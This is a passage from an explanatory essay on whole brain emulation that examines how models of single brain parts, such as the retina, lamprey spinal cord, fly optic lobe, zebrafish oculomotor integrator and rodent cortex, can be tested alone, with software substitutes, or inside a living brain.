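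The lamprey's spinal cord suits component testing because its output is recognisable. A tester can check whether a model reproduces the rhythm, the left-right alternation and the delay along the cord, and whether all three change correctly when excitation increases. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote in 2008 that models in neuroscience were usually far simpler than the systems they represented. They listed the lamprey's swimming network among a few exceptions, along with the lobster's stomatogastric ganglion, and cited a 2007 lamprey model by Kozlov, Lansner and colleagues.

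That remark concerns the models' level of detail, and a detailed model can still be wrong. Many different circuits might produce the correct swimming rhythm, as with the pyloric rhythm, so matching that rhythm would be only modest evidence that a model has the right neurons and synapses.

The isolated cord is motionless, so it also lacks feedback from movement. In a swimming lamprey, cells in the cord respond to stretching as the body bends and send signals back to the circuit that caused the bending. An experimenter can bend the isolated cord to test how the circuit responds to stretching, but a model of the complete feedback loop must also include the body and the water.

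### Motion detection from the fly's wiring

The retina models were trained on recordings of the cells they were meant to predict. Lappalainen and colleagues instead built their model of the fruit fly's motion pathways starting from the wiring, without using recordings of neural activity. The model covers 64 types of neuron in the optic lobe, the part of the brain behind the eye. It has 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections, arranged in a repeating pattern across the visual field.

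A connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons but not how strong each synapse is or how quickly the neurons respond. To limit the unknowns, Lappalainen and colleagues assumed that all neurons of one type share the same time constant and resting voltage, and that every synapse from one type to another has the same strength. This left 734 free parameters, compared with well over a million if they had not known the wiring. They then adjusted these parameters until the network, with a small decoder, could estimate motion in video clips.

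The 50 trained versions of the model reached similar performance with different parameters. Physiologists had already established whether 32 types of neuron respond more strongly to light getting brighter or darker. The median prediction across versions was right for all 32 types, and the version that performed best on the task was right for 30. The models also predicted that T4 and T5 cells would respond selectively to the direction of motion and that their main input cells would not.

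The versions differed in how one type of T4 cell responded to motion. In real flies, this cell prefers upward motion. It preferred upward motion in one group of versions, preferred downward motion in another, and had no preference in a third. The average task error was 5.297 in the correct group and 5.316 in the group with the direction reversed, a difference of less than 0.4 percent, so good task performance was weak evidence that a version had the right mechanism. But a recording from this one cell type would be enough to identify the correct group, which also had the right responses in two types of inhibitory neuron that send input to the T4 cell.

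The model made some mistakes even in the best group. For example, it predicted the wrong direction for the voltage change in Tm4 cells in response to a brief flash. It also leaves out electrical synapses, some nonlinear effects of chemical synapses, and neuromodulation, so it cannot change its speed tuning when the fly starts to fly.

Both the wiring and the task were necessary. With the correct wiring but random values for the unknown parameters, the network still predicted responses to light and dark well but direction selectivity poorly. Training it on the task with only a rough outline of which cell types connect also gave poor predictions.

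These comparisons come closer than the salamander experiments to testing fidelity in place, because physiologists usually record from the fly's visual neurons in a living fly with its brain intact. The modellers could still leave most of that brain out of their models. But they mainly compared which stimuli each cell responds to most strongly and the general shape of its response, which are easier to get right than its exact voltage from moment to moment.

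To find out when this method should work elsewhere, Lappalainen and colleagues also tested it on artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits, predicting the activity of their neurons from the wiring and the task. When only 10 percent of the possible connections existed, the predicted and true activity had a median correlation of 0.85. At 80 percent, it fell to 0.38. Adding a noisy estimate of each connection's strength raised the correlation above 0.9 at every density. Measuring synaptic strengths is therefore much more useful for modelling densely connected circuits.

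### Holding the eyes still

When a fish moves its eyes to one side, a circuit in its hindbrain turns a brief signal for the speed of the movement into steady firing that holds the eyes in their new position. Neuroscientists call this circuit the oculomotor integrator because it sums velocity over time to give position. It is a useful counterpart to the retina because it depends on feedback between its neurons.

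Vishwanathan, Sood and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting modular functions and neural coding of behavior*, reconstructed 2,884 neurons and 75,163 synapses from the hindbrain of one larval zebrafish. From these they identified a group of neurons concerned with eye movements and built a simple linear model of it. The strength of the connection from neuron *j* to neuron *i* was

W(i,j) = ± β · N(i,j) / N(i)

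Here *N(i,j)* is the number of synapses from *j* to *i*, and *N(i)* is the total number that *i* receives, including those from outside the model. The sign is negative for one group of inhibitory neurons and positive for the rest, and *β* scales all the connections by the same factor.

The modellers omitted input from the other half of the hindbrain because earlier experiments had shown that each half can sustain the activity alone. They also omitted connections with a neighbouring group of neurons that controls body movements.

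The model predicted that firing would depend weakly on eye position in neurons that receive signals from the balance organs, more strongly on average in the integrator, and most strongly in the neurons that control the eye muscles. Recordings from other zebrafish larvae, which were moving their eyes spontaneously in the dark, showed the same order and similar distributions. However, the model's eye-muscle neurons formed two distinct groups that were not clearly visible in the recordings.

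Some of the agreement was built in. Vishwanathan and colleagues chose *β* to make the activity persist, so the model did not predict persistence. They also scaled its average sensitivity to match the recorded integrator neurons. The differences between populations and the shapes of the distributions are better evidence, because the modellers did not fit these separately.

The wiring and the recordings came from different fish, so nobody could compare the model with the real circuit neuron by neuron. The model's predictions failed when Vishwanathan and colleagues shuffled all its connections, but remained reasonably accurate when they divided the network into two groups and shuffled the connections within and between the groups separately. The comparison with real fish therefore supports the model's division into groups much more than it supports the individual connections.

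Recordings without a wiring diagram leave even more room for error. *Optogenetic perturbations reveal the dynamics of an oculomotor integrator* (Gonçalves, Arrenberg and colleagues, 2014) shows that the kind of model usually used to explain this circuit has many possible versions, with different balances of excitation and inhibition.

The model fit the recordings best when its neurons had a time constant of about one second, far longer than the 20 milliseconds in the earlier example of short-term memory. With the longer time constant, the circuit can tolerate larger errors in feedback strength. By the formula from that example, *τ*/(1 − *AB*), activity that lasts about ten seconds requires a feedback strength *AB* of 0.9 if *τ* is one second, but 0.998 if *τ* is 20 milliseconds. If the feedback were 5 percent too strong, activity would last about 18 seconds in the slower circuit but grow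 without limit in the faster one.

### What makes a part testable

In each of these cases, the experimenter can supply or identify the main input, and the output is something a tester can recognise.

| Part | Main input in the tests | Where signals mainly travel | Output to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | Images | From the light receptors to the ganglion cells | Spikes sent to the brain |
| Lamprey spinal cord | A chemical that excites neurons | In loops within the cord | Swimming rhythm |
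| Fly motion pathways | Moving images | Mostly inwards from the eye | Responses to motion |
| Zebrafish integrator | Brief signals for eye velocity | In loops within each half of the hindbrain | Firing that holds eye position |

A part that relies on feedback can still be tested alone if its boundary does not cut through the loops it needs. In the lamprey's spinal cord and the zebrafish integrator, the loops that sustain activity lie mostly within the tissue that the experimenter or modeller kept. In the mouse's frontal cortex, the loop that holds a planned movement runs out to the thalamus and back, so a cut around the cortex breaks it.

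Knowing a component's function also helps to validate it, though less than one might expect. Neuroscientists still disagree about whether the retina mainly compresses the current image or predicts the next one. *Temporal prediction captures retinal spiking responses across animal species* (Taylor, Zenke and colleagues, 2026) found that a network of spiking neurons trained to predict natural films about 100 milliseconds ahead developed several behaviours of real retinas, including anticipation of motion. But a tester can compare a model's spikes with a retina's without knowing which view is right. Function becomes important when the spikes differ and the tester has to decide whether the difference matters, or when a modeller uses a task to set unknown parameters.

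Researchers chose these parts partly because they were accessible and easy to control, so their success is weak evidence of how many other parts would pass. Sandberg and Bostrom expected cortical columns and the hippocampus to be harder than the retina because the inputs, outputs and function of both were poorly characterised.

### Practising on synthetic tissue

When nobody knows the right answer for a piece of real tissue, modellers can practise on artificial tissue with a known answer. Carboncopies, a nonprofit that works on whole brain emulation, has designed a competition on this principle. Carboncopies' *The Brain Emulation Challenge* likens the competition to ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that helped researchers compare computer vision systems on equal terms.

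The organisers generate a virtual piece of brain tissue with known neurons, synapses and function. From this they simulate the data that a laboratory might collect, such as electron microscope images. Contestants receive only the data and have to build a working model from it. The organisers then compare the model with the original circuit. The tasks become harder in stages, and the organisers state which biological features each stage includes.

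Carboncopies' *Meaningful operations in core neuronal circuits* describes the practice circuits and their functions. The simplest has seven neurons and spikes when one of its two inputs is active but not when both are. Another stores seven patterns that represent places in a maze. The score depends most on whether the reconstructed circuit still performs the hidden function. Contestants also receive a measure of how closely the wiring matches the original and a list of the changes needed to correct it.

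This would meet a need. Zanichelli and colleagues list the lack of standard evaluation criteria among the field's main obstacles. Carboncopies (2025) stated in its December newsletter that there was no validated working model of any brain, even for animals with a few hundred neurons, and it was still preparing to launch the competition at that time.

The Challenge tests the method that turns a scan into a model. Suppose a method recovers 99 percent of the synapses in virtual tissue but consistently underestimates their strength. The modeller can find the fault by looking up the true strengths. If the tissue were real, the modeller might blame the resulting errors on missing neuromodulators or damage from slicing.

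Success would not show that the virtual tissue resembles a brain. The organisers say some of their assumptions about how neurons represent information are almost certainly wrong or incomplete. They suggest thinking of the tissue as coming from a newly discovered species, related to known animals but with some unexpected differences. For instance, if the generator leaves out neuropeptides, a reconstruction method that ignores them could get a perfect score and then fail on a real worm.

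Failure is more informative, because a method that cannot recover a circuit made only of known neuron and synapse types from clean data is unlikely to do better with real cortex. The Challenge could rule out bad methods before anyone spends years applying them to brains.

Virtual tissue could also help test whether parts validated in isolation still work once rejoined, although that is not the purpose of the Challenge. Someone could cut a patch out of a large virtual circuit, reconstruct it, test the reconstruction alone, and then put it back into the circuit. Because every signal in the virtual circuit is available, the tester could measure exactly how much of the patch's normal range the tests had covered and whether errors grew after rejoining. The results would apply only to circuits like the virtual one, but they would show which kinds of test predict success after rejoining.

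### How far these successes extend to cortex

Visual cortex, like the retina, has the important advantage that an experimenter can choose what the animal sees. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* describes a network that predicts neural activity in several visual areas of the mouse cortex. After training on responses to natural videos, the network also accurately predicted responses to noise patterns and still images. Adapting it to a new mouse took relatively little additional data.

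So a recurrent circuit in an intact brain can be at least partly predictable from its external input, but predicting its activity doesn't validate it as an isolated component. The recordings contain the effects of the thalamus, neighbouring areas and neuromodulators as well as the local circuit. A network trained on them can reproduce these combined effects without separating them, and may give the right response through the wrong mechanism. If someone connected it to an emulated thalamus, some of the thalamic processing might happen twice.

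The methods that worked in flies and fish would also be harder to apply to most of the cortex. Lappalainen and colleagues could treat all neurons of a type as identical because the fly's optic lobe repeats the same arrangement hundreds of times. Vishwanathan and colleagues could leave out half of the hindbrain because physiologists had already shown that the other half works without it. For most cortical areas, modellers have neither a structure this regular nor a part they can leave out without affecting the function.

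A cortical modeller could look for better boundaries than the ones anatomists or surgeons find convenient. For a planned movement in the mouse, a part that included both the frontal area and the connected thalamus would contain the loop that holds the plan. That part would still need outside inputs, but they might be easier to characterise than the signals the two structures exchange every few milliseconds.

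Physiologists can search for such boundaries by silencing neighbouring regions one at a time in a living animal and seeing which losses matter, as Guo and colleagues did. If a few connections account for most of the effect, the modeller can include their sources or measure their signals. If many regions each contribute a little, extending the boundary will help less, and the part may have to include a large share of the brain before it can be tested alone. Primary visual cortex is a more promising place to start than association cortex because experimenters can control its visual input by showing the animal a film. Association cortex receives signals from many other areas, and experimenters have no comparable way to control its input.

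## Can a substitute for the rest of the brain be supplied in software?

When an experimenter cannot control a circuit's input, a modeller can try to generate it in software. The simplest substitute is random noise. More realistic ones include recordings from a living brain, a coarse model of the whole brain, and detailed models of the neighbouring regions. According to the argument for early integration, none of these is adequate unless it amounts to a working model of the rest of the brain.

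### Noise in place of missing synapses

The model of rat somatosensory cortex by Isbister and colleagues came from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to build detailed brain models from laboratory data. They ran most of their tests on seven adjoining columns of the model, with about 210,000 neurons. They estimate that for every synapse in this part, about seven more are missing. Their first simulations, which did not replace the missing input, produced no activity.

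They replaced the input by giving each cell body a fluctuating excitatory conductance, as if channels were opening and closing while distant cells fired:

dg/dt = −(g − g₀)/τ + random noise

The conductance *g* fluctuates randomly but tends to return to its average, *g₀*, at a rate set by *τ*. Each neuron receives independent noise. The modellers included no inhibitory noise because they judged that the local inhibitory neurons supply enough inhibition.

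When every neuron received the same level of noise, some populations became very active while others stayed silent, or the whole network burst together. Isbister and colleagues therefore set the noise separately for nine populations, divided by layer and by whether the cells are excitatory or inhibitory. They calibrated it in three steps:

1. Disconnect the neurons from one another and find the firing rate that each level of noise produces.
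2. Reconnect them, run ten simulations of 6.5 seconds each, and measure how the connections change those rates.
3. Choose new noise levels from the result, and repeat until the rates reach their targets.

The first calibration took five rounds. The modellers aimed for the same fraction of the recorded firing rate in every population, because electrodes outside the cells tend to pick up the most active neurons and so exaggerate the average by an unknown amount. They tried ten fractions, from 10 to 100 percent, and also varied the calcium concentration and the size of the noise's fluctuations. Of the 60 combinations, 59 avoided network-wide bursts.

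One result suggests that the noise does represent the missing axons. The populations that needed the most added conductance were generally those missing the most synapses, according to a separate estimate based on synapse density along dendrites.

The modellers then simulated a whisker flick by activating some fibres from the thalamus. They checked whether each population's response began and faded at about the right time, and 21 of 72 settings passed. In those settings, the responses were also close in size to those in living rats for much of the range. But inhibitory cells in layer 4 responded too late, and excitatory cells responded slightly too strongly in layers 2 and 3 and slightly too weakly in layers 4 and 5. The recordings from living rats came from barrel cortex, the whisker area, which the model leaves out. Isbister and colleagues knew of no similar data for the areas they had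 modelled.

### Does fitting the noise use up the test data?

It uses up some of the data. A model cannot earn credit for firing rates that its builders adjusted the noise to produce, but they can still test it on other measurements. In this case the measurements from living animals had different roles:

| Measurement | How the modellers used it | What agreement can show |
|---|---|---|
| Firing rates without a stimulus | To set the noise | Very little about the circuit |
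| Responses to whisker movement | To choose among settings, and to help set one synaptic strength | Something, since few settings could be adjusted |
| Effect of silencing layer 4 on cells in layers 2 and 3 | As a test, after matching the light's direct effect on layer 4 | That the circuit passes on the change correctly |
| Effect of activating one type of inhibitory cell on responses to visual contrast | As a test, after tuning the stimulus in 45 simulations | That the change caused by the light is right, more than the original response |

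The synaptic strength in the second row is an exception to the modellers' rule against readjusting synapses to improve network activity. They had no measurement for the connection from the thalamus to excitatory cells in layer 5. They would normally have averaged the strengths of two similar connections, but they used the larger of the two because of the responses it produced in the network.

The model passed the layer 4 test, because silencing those cells weakened the response in layers 2 and 3, as it does in mice. In the contrast test, it reproduced most of the effects of the light, but its somatostatin inhibitory cells were not robustly tuned to contrast, unlike those in the original experiment.

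A reviewer of *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part II)*, which presents these results, objected that the model does not really reproduce them all with one set of parameters, because the overall level of stimulation changes between simulations. The authors replied that the different settings represent real uncertainty about the living brain, such as how much electrode recordings overestimate firing rates. They used a single setting for the later experiments on the seven columns, including both tests in the table.

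Fitting the noise can also hide errors in the wiring. Isbister and colleagues built a second version of the model, with inhibitory connections rearranged to match trends seen under the electron microscope in mouse cortex. The rearrangement changed the firing rates, but recalibrating the noise brought them back to their targets, so both wiring diagrams passed the same firing-rate test. The two versions still responded differently to a whisker flick. Responses in the rewired version were stronger in layers 2 and 3, slightly weaker in layers 5 and 6, and later in every layer.

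This matters because the original wiring may contain many errors. *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part I, anatomy)*, a companion paper by Reimann, Bolaños-Puchet and colleagues, describes the model's anatomy. One of its reviewers pointed out that the modelled connection probabilities disagree with experimental data in about half the cases. The data are uncertain too, and Reimann and colleagues note that published values for one type of connection range from zero to 88 percent.

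Each neuron also receives independent noise, so the model lacks the shared input fluctuations that make real neurons vary together. Isbister and colleagues expect that adding these fluctuations would make the network's activity more correlated. Unlike real input, the noise carries no information about what the animal is doing and does not respond to anything the circuit does.

### Replaying recorded input

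Recorded input can restore the timing that noise lacks. The whisker simulations used a simple form of replay, in which each active thalamic fibre received spike times drawn from the average response of thalamic neurons in living rats. The modellers shortened the end of that response because the thalamic recordings used whisker movements lasting 3 milliseconds, while the cortical recordings used movements lasting 2.

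A full replay would supply the recorded spikes of every axon that enters a region. Nobody can make such a recording in a mammal, and even a perfect one would test the model only in open loop.

The earlier example of positive feedback shows how replay can understate an error. With an outside signal of 1, the part's output settles at 9 and its total input at 10. Replay gives the model this input of 10 regardless of the model's output, so a gain that is 5 percent too high produces an error of only 5 percent, compared with 91 percent in the closed loop. Replay is still a better test than most done in a dish, because it uses inputs that the part actually receives, but it does not show how the loop would change the part's errors.

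Replay fails more obviously when the tester intervenes. Suppose the tester silences a model of the mouse's frontal cortex while replaying thalamic spikes recorded during a normal trial. The replayed spikes stay the same, but the real thalamus lost most of its activity when Guo and colleagues silenced the cortex.

A replay can also give the model cortex the answer it is being tested on. Thalamic activity in those mice also predicted the lick, so a model cortex that cannot remember anything might still show the correct activity throughout the wait. A tester could check for this by stopping the replay partway through the wait and supplying the thalamic input another way, such as with a model that responds to the cortex.

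### Predicting the next step and running alone

The same problem arises when a model predicts a circuit's own activity. In a step-by-step test, the model predicts each value from the true activity up to that point. In a free-running test, the model's own output becomes its next input.

A model can do very well in the step-by-step test simply because brain activity changes little from one moment to the next. Suppose a circuit's activity *x* follows the rule

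x(t+1) = 0.98 · x(t) + random noise

An exact model of this rule explains 96.04 percent of the variance in the next value, and a model that always predicts no change explains 96.00 percent. Only the exact model includes the tendency to return to a baseline. If each model runs alone with random noise added at every step, the exact model stays near the baseline, while the no-change model drifts away. After 1,000 steps, the variance across the no-change model's runs is about 40 times what it should be.

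A step-by-step test measures the new error at each step, *ε* in the earlier formula. It provides almost no information about *L*, the factor by which existing errors grow or shrink, because the tester removes the accumulated error at each step.

A free-running test needs suitable measures too, since even a perfect model would not match every recorded spike. There are several ways to separate this harmless divergence from real drift:

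- Measure the error at increasing times ahead, and compare it with how quickly two recordings that start in similar states diverge.
- Compare long-run statistics, such as the spread of firing rates, the correlations between neurons and the strength of rhythms at each frequency.
- Check how often the model changes state, and whether it gets stuck in one or enters states that the real circuit never does.
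- Disturb the model briefly and compare its recovery with that of the real circuit.

Checking only average firing rates may not reveal the problem, because the no-change model has the correct average over many runs even though individual runs drift far from it.

### A coarse brain around a detailed region

A substitute has to respond to the part to close the loop. One approach models a region of interest in detail and the rest of the brain coarsely. The Virtual Brain, a widely used simulation platform, represents each region by a few equations for its average activity and connects the regions according to brain scans. In a co-simulation, it exchanges signals with a network of individual spiking neurons running alongside it.

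Meier, Perdikis and colleagues (2022), in *Virtual deep brain stimulation*, used this method to study a treatment for Parkinson's disease in which surgeons implant electrodes deep in the brain. They modeled in detail the thalamus and the basal ganglia, a group of structures involved in controlling movement. They took the spiking neurons from an existing model whose builders had fitted the connections to brain scans of individual people. Each coarse cortical region drives the basal ganglia through 600 artificial spike trains, generated from that region's average firing rate. In the other direction, the software counts the spikes in each detailed population and smooths the count over about 100 milliseconds to produce a rate that influences the cortex.

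Much is lost at this boundary. Only firing rates cross it, so neither side can pass on a chemical signal such as dopamine. The smoothing also removes most fast rhythms on the way back to the cortex. A fluctuation at 20 cycles per second, within the range that is often exaggerated in Parkinson's disease, shrinks to about 8 percent of its size:

1/√(1 + (2π × 20 × 0.1)²) ≈ 0.08

The surrounding brain that Meier and colleagues modelled is also incomplete. It included only the left hemisphere, and 30 of its 57 regions had no connections to the rest. Their atlas of fibre tracts covers the pathways between the cortex and the basal ganglia but not those between cortical regions.

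They adjusted the strength of the cortical input by trial and error until the basal ganglia fired at about the same rates as in a version driven by a simple spike generator. The final rates were within 1 spike per second of the target for every population except one, which was within 2. This shows that the new surroundings didn't disrupt the existing model, but it isn't evidence that they behave like a real cortex, because the target rates came from another simulation.

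The modellers then simulated deep brain stimulation for one patient and compared the results with one healthy person. Stimulation raised activity in the patient's thalamus towards the healthy level. For the internal globus pallidus, which inhibits the thalamus, they modelled stimulation as a current that suppresses the target, and this assumption largely guaranteed the rise. Stimulating the subthalamic nucleus gave a more informative result, because activity in the thalamus rose even though the globus pallidus also fired more. *Imaging-informed brain simulations predict personalized DBS response* (2025), a conference abstract on later work with this model, states that the 2022 version had not been linked to patients' clinical outcomes.

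A coarse model of the rest of the brain does not always receive signals back from the detailed part it surrounds. In *Co-simulation framework combining a microscopically detailed point neuron model*, Tartarini, Triebkorn and colleagues (2026) connected a model of CA1, part of the human hippocampus, to a surrounding coarse model of a spreading epileptic seizure. In this preliminary version, they switched off the signals from CA1 back to the rest of the brain. They checked that spikes in CA1 kept time with the seizure in the coarse model, but they had set the conversion between the two models so that each large seizure wave would trigger at least one spike. The result confirms that the two programs communicate properly, which is verification rather than validation.

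The software can handle the timing of the exchange well. *Arbor-TVB*, which describes another such system, explains that the two simulators need to exchange data only once per shortest delay between regions, since no signal can arrive sooner. *Multiscale co-simulation design pattern for neuroscience applications* describes software that lets users replace either simulator. A tester could then run the same detailed region inside two different coarse brains. If the region behaves almost identically in both, the choice between them matters little for that test. If it doesn't, the tester has to find out which coarse brain is closer to the real one.

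### Detailed models of the neighbours

The most realistic substitute is a detailed model of the surrounding tissue. Isbister and colleagues tried this by running their full model, which covers eight neighbouring areas. The added connections gave neurons 45 percent more synapses on average. The researchers kept the noise levels they had calibrated on the seven columns.

Activity was stable with targets of 10 to 25 percent of the recorded firing rates, but at 30 percent the whole network burst together. The later experiments on the seven columns used the 30 percent setting. So a piece of cortex that passed its tests with noise substituting for the rest of the brain became unstable with the same noise once it was joined to its neighbours.

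Isbister and colleagues take this to mean that the real tissue cannot sustain higher firing rates, which fits other estimates of how much electrode recordings overestimate them. Another possible reason is that the model received some of its input twice. The noise already stood in for synapses from neighbouring areas, and the full model then added many of those synapses explicitly. A fairer test would reduce the noise to compensate for the added synapses, then check whether the bursts remained.

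The change was clearer in the correlations than in the average firing rates. The more active areas modestly exceeded the 25 percent target, reaching about 30 to 35 percent. But the columns split into two groups. In one, activity was only slightly more correlated than in the seven columns run alone, while in the other the correlations were close to the maximum. Most of this difference arose in layer 6.

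The response to a whisker flick hardly changed in the stimulated area, where its delay and decay were very similar to those in the seven columns alone. Activity also spread through strong connections to distant areas, but took 60 to 100 milliseconds to reach them. For the first response to a brief stimulus, noise was therefore almost as good a substitute as detailed neighbours. According to the editors' assessment of *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part II)*, the reviewers also thought that a much smaller portion of the model could probably have produced the same results.

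In 2018, Schmidt and colleagues published a model of the macaque visual cortex that connects many areas, each with its own network of spiking neurons. Noise still stands in for the rest of the brain. The activity became more realistic when they strengthened the connections between areas. Testing each area alone could not have shown how strong those connections should be, because the connections are part of the combined system.

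Each neighbouring component added to the substitute is another model that needs testing, and it has missing inputs of its own. If the modeller keeps adding neighbours to supply those inputs, the substitute eventually becomes an integrated brain, and the modeller is testing all of it rather than one component.

### How accurate does the substitute have to be?

A defender of early integration can object that only an emulation of the rest of the brain could faithfully substitute for it. If so, researchers would have to build almost the whole emulation before they could test one part this way, even though the test was meant to come first.

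The reply is that the part is affected only by what crosses its boundary. Let *y* be the signals that the part sends out, *z* the signals that come back, and *s* everything else that affects the rest of the brain, such as what the animal sees and whether it is asleep. The substitute needs a rule *h* that gives the right return signals:

z(t) = h(y up to time t, s)

A software substitute does not need to reproduce the neurons or synapses of the rest of the brain. In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, it has to simulate the rest of the brain but not emulate it. It has to be right only under the conditions tested, so a substitute used to test one second of a planned movement could ignore sleep, hunger and most of the animal's memories.

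The whisker results support this reply for brief responses, since replacing noise with detailed neighbours changed them little. But both versions were simulations, so this cannot show that either set of surroundings matches a real brain. The bursting in the full model supports the objection, although the doubled input weakens that evidence. Guo and colleagues' experiments also count against the simplest substitutes. They found that a frontal area loses its planning activity without the thalamus, so it needs return signals that respond to it within milliseconds.

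How accurate *h* has to be depends on the loop. In the positive feedback example, making the return signal 5 percent too strong raises the output by 82 percent, even if the model of the part is perfect. In the negative feedback example, the same mistake lowers the output by about 4 percent. A rough model of the surroundings may therefore be good enough for some circuits but not for others.

A substitute that only has to work for one task might be quite simple, especially if the signals crossing the boundary are combinations of only a few patterns. But one that works across everything an animal does would have to remember, learn and change state as the rest of the brain does. For a patch of association cortex, such a substitute might be nearly as hard to build as an emulation.

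A modeller also needs evidence that the substitute is right. Even if the simulated part and the substitute together match a recording, their errors may be cancelling out, as when recalibrated noise compensated for a change in wiring. To test the substitute separately, someone would have to record the signals entering the real part in a living animal, change what the part sends out, and check whether the signals coming back change as the substitute predicts.

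## Can a model of one part be tested inside a living brain?

Experimenters can test a model's fidelity in place, inside a living brain, without first emulating the rest of the brain in software. They can record the signals that enter and leave a part and check whether the model predicts the output from the input. They can also silence the part, connect the model in its place, and see whether the animal still behaves normally.

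### Recording at the borders of a part

Engineers have a similar problem when they want a model of one unit in a chemical plant without shutting down the rest. *Identification of dynamic models in complex networks with prediction error methods* (2013) gives conditions for solving it when the wiring of the network is known. Van den Hof, Dankers and Weerts (2017), in *Identification in Dynamic Networks*, explain the method for linear systems. Each signal *y* in the network is a sum:

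y(t) = G₁·u₁(t) + G₂·u₂(t) + … + r(t) + v(t)

The *u* terms are the other signals that feed it directly, *r* is anything the experimenter adds, and *v* is an unmeasured disturbance. Each *G*, called a module, describes how one signal affects another, including any delay or smoothing. The task is to find one module from recordings of the working network.

Feedback can bias the result. Take the earlier part with a gain of 9, in a loop where the rest of the brain opposes its output (*B* = −1). Suppose the part also produces random activity *v* of its own, and an outside signal *r* of equal variance enters the loop at the part's input:

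y = 9u + v, u = r − y

Some of the random activity travels round the loop and returns as input, so the input and the disturbance are correlated. Someone who fits a straight line to the output against the input will find a gain of

[9·var(r) − var(v)] / [var(r) + var(v)] = 4

The same bias would mislead a tester. If *r* and *v* each have a variance of 1, the correct model (gain 9) predicts the output with an error variance of 1, compared with 0.5 for a wrong model (gain 4). The output has a variance of only 0.82, so the correct model does worse than one that always predicts the average. If the outside signal stops varying, the fitted gain becomes −1, which is 1/*B* and describes the rest of the loop instead of the part.

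This example assumes that the feedback returns too quickly for the recordings to show any delay. If they do show the delay, a tester can use what Van den Hof and colleagues call the direct method, which models the disturbance along with the part. With enough data, it finds the right answer if

- the tester records the output and every signal that feeds it directly
- every loop through the output contains a delay
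- the disturbances at different points in the network are uncorrelated
- the inputs vary enough to reveal what each one does
- the set of candidate models includes the true one.

Ramaswamy and Van den Hof (2019), in *A local direct method for module identification in dynamic networks*, extend the approach to correlated disturbances.

The tester can sometimes leave out an input. Besides the input of interest, the tester needs to record only one signal on every other route from that input to the output, and one on every loop from the output back to itself. But an unrecorded signal that affects both a recorded input and the output, known as a confounder, will bias the estimate. In an example from Van den Hof and colleagues, the output has four inputs. The rule about routes allows the tester to drop one of them, but that input would then be a confounder, so the tester has to record it. In a brain,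 arousal is a likely confounder because it changes activity in many regions at once.

A second method gets around confounders by having experimenters disturb the network themselves. It uses only the part of each input that follows a signal they control, which in a brain might be randomly timed pulses of light that activate certain neurons. Arousal doesn't follow the timing of the pulses, so its effects average out. In the worked example, three recorded inputs are then enough, and the loops no longer need a delay. However, the pulses must affect the output only through the recorded inputs.

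The choice of border also affects how much the tester has to record. Galvão da Mata, Hansson and Andersen (2026), in *Prediction Error Method for Identification of Subnetworks of Dynamical Systems*, model several modules at once and treat the signals that enter the group as known inputs. If one of the group's outputs can influence those inputs, the tester must record that output or reconstruct it from other recordings. In their example, the group contains three of seven modules and only one of its outputs can influence its inputs, so recording that output and the inputs is enough. If such an output can be neither recorded nor reconstructed, the tester can move the border outwards to include more modules, in the worst case the whole network.

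For linear networks, this partly settles the dispute about early integration. A part can be tested in place if its border is small and measurable, but if the border is too large or too hard to measure, the tester has to model the whole network. Real neurons are not linear, since they have thresholds and adapt, and the wiring of a mammal's brain is mostly unknown. The theory can therefore help identify what might go wrong when testing a part in a brain, but it can't guarantee that the test will work.

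### Predicting the activity of mouse visual cortex

To meet these conditions for a patch of cortex, an experimenter would have to record nearly every axon that enters it. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, calcium imaging, which infers activity from a fluorescent signal, now covers about one million cortical neurons in a mouse, or about 1.4 percent of the neurons in its brain. Voltage imaging, which can detect single spikes, covers tens of thousands, and electrodes cover several thousand. Coverage is much better in some small animals.

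Recording speed is also a problem. Most of the scans used in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* captured an image about every 160 milliseconds, whereas Guo and colleagues found that the thalamus drives frontal cortex within about 5 milliseconds. In recordings this slow, a loop between the two regions would appear instantaneous, as in the example where the wrong model won.

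The foundation model can be tested without recording the cortex's inputs because the border around the part under test is much wider, taking in everything from the eye to the visual cortex. The model's inputs are the video on a screen and the mouse's eye position, running speed and pupil size. The mouse cannot change the video, so the main input is free of feedback.

The modellers trained a shared core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice, covering about 66,000 neurons. They then froze the core and fitted the rest of the model to new mice using natural videos alone. The tests included noise patterns, still images, drifting striped patches, flashing dots and fields of moving dots. They scored the model by the correlation between predicted and recorded responses, adjusted so that a perfect model would score 1. With 16 minutes of video from a new mouse, the median score for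 the striped patches was above 0.55. Models trained on a single mouse needed more than an hour of video to do as well.

The model also predicted which orientation each neuron prefers. The median error was 4 degrees among the 11 percent of neurons with the strongest preference and 7 degrees among a broader group of 43 percent.

These results are good evidence that the model captures something general about how the mouse's visual system responds to images. But they cover few of the animal's states, because every mouse watched passively with its head fixed. The score is also insensitive to some errors. Removing the module that handles running and pupil size lowered accuracy by only 2.8 percent, so a model that left out arousal could still score well.

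The model calculates each neuron's activity as a weighted sum of features from the shared core, and its neurons send no signals to one another, so it is not an emulation. Silencing a thousand of them would leave the others unchanged. The weights do contain some information about anatomy. In MICrONS, a project that recorded from a cubic millimetre of one mouse's visual cortex and then mapped its wiring, the weights predicted which of 11 types a neuron belonged to with 32 percent accuracy, compared with 9 percent by chance, but predicting a cell's type does not reproduce its effects on its neighbours.

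The predictive model could still help to validate an emulation. Mapping the wiring destroyed the MICrONS mouse's brain, so nobody can record its responses to new films. A modeller could instead compare how the predictive model and a mechanistic model built from the wiring respond to those films, and investigate where they disagree.

While the animal is alive, an experimenter can run a harder test by using the model to generate the stimuli. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* describes a procedure called an inception loop. The experimenters recorded responses to 5,100 natural images, trained a network to predict them, used the network to create new images, and showed these to the same neurons. This can expose errors that a random sample of images would miss, because the new images are based on the model's predictions of what each neuron responds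 to.

### Connecting a model neuron to a living one

Replacing a part requires a connection that works in both directions. For single neurons, the dynamic clamp provides one. A computer reads the voltage of a living neuron through a fine glass pipette, calculates the current that a missing channel or synapse would have passed, injects that current, and repeats the process many times:

I(t) = g(t) · [E − V(t)]

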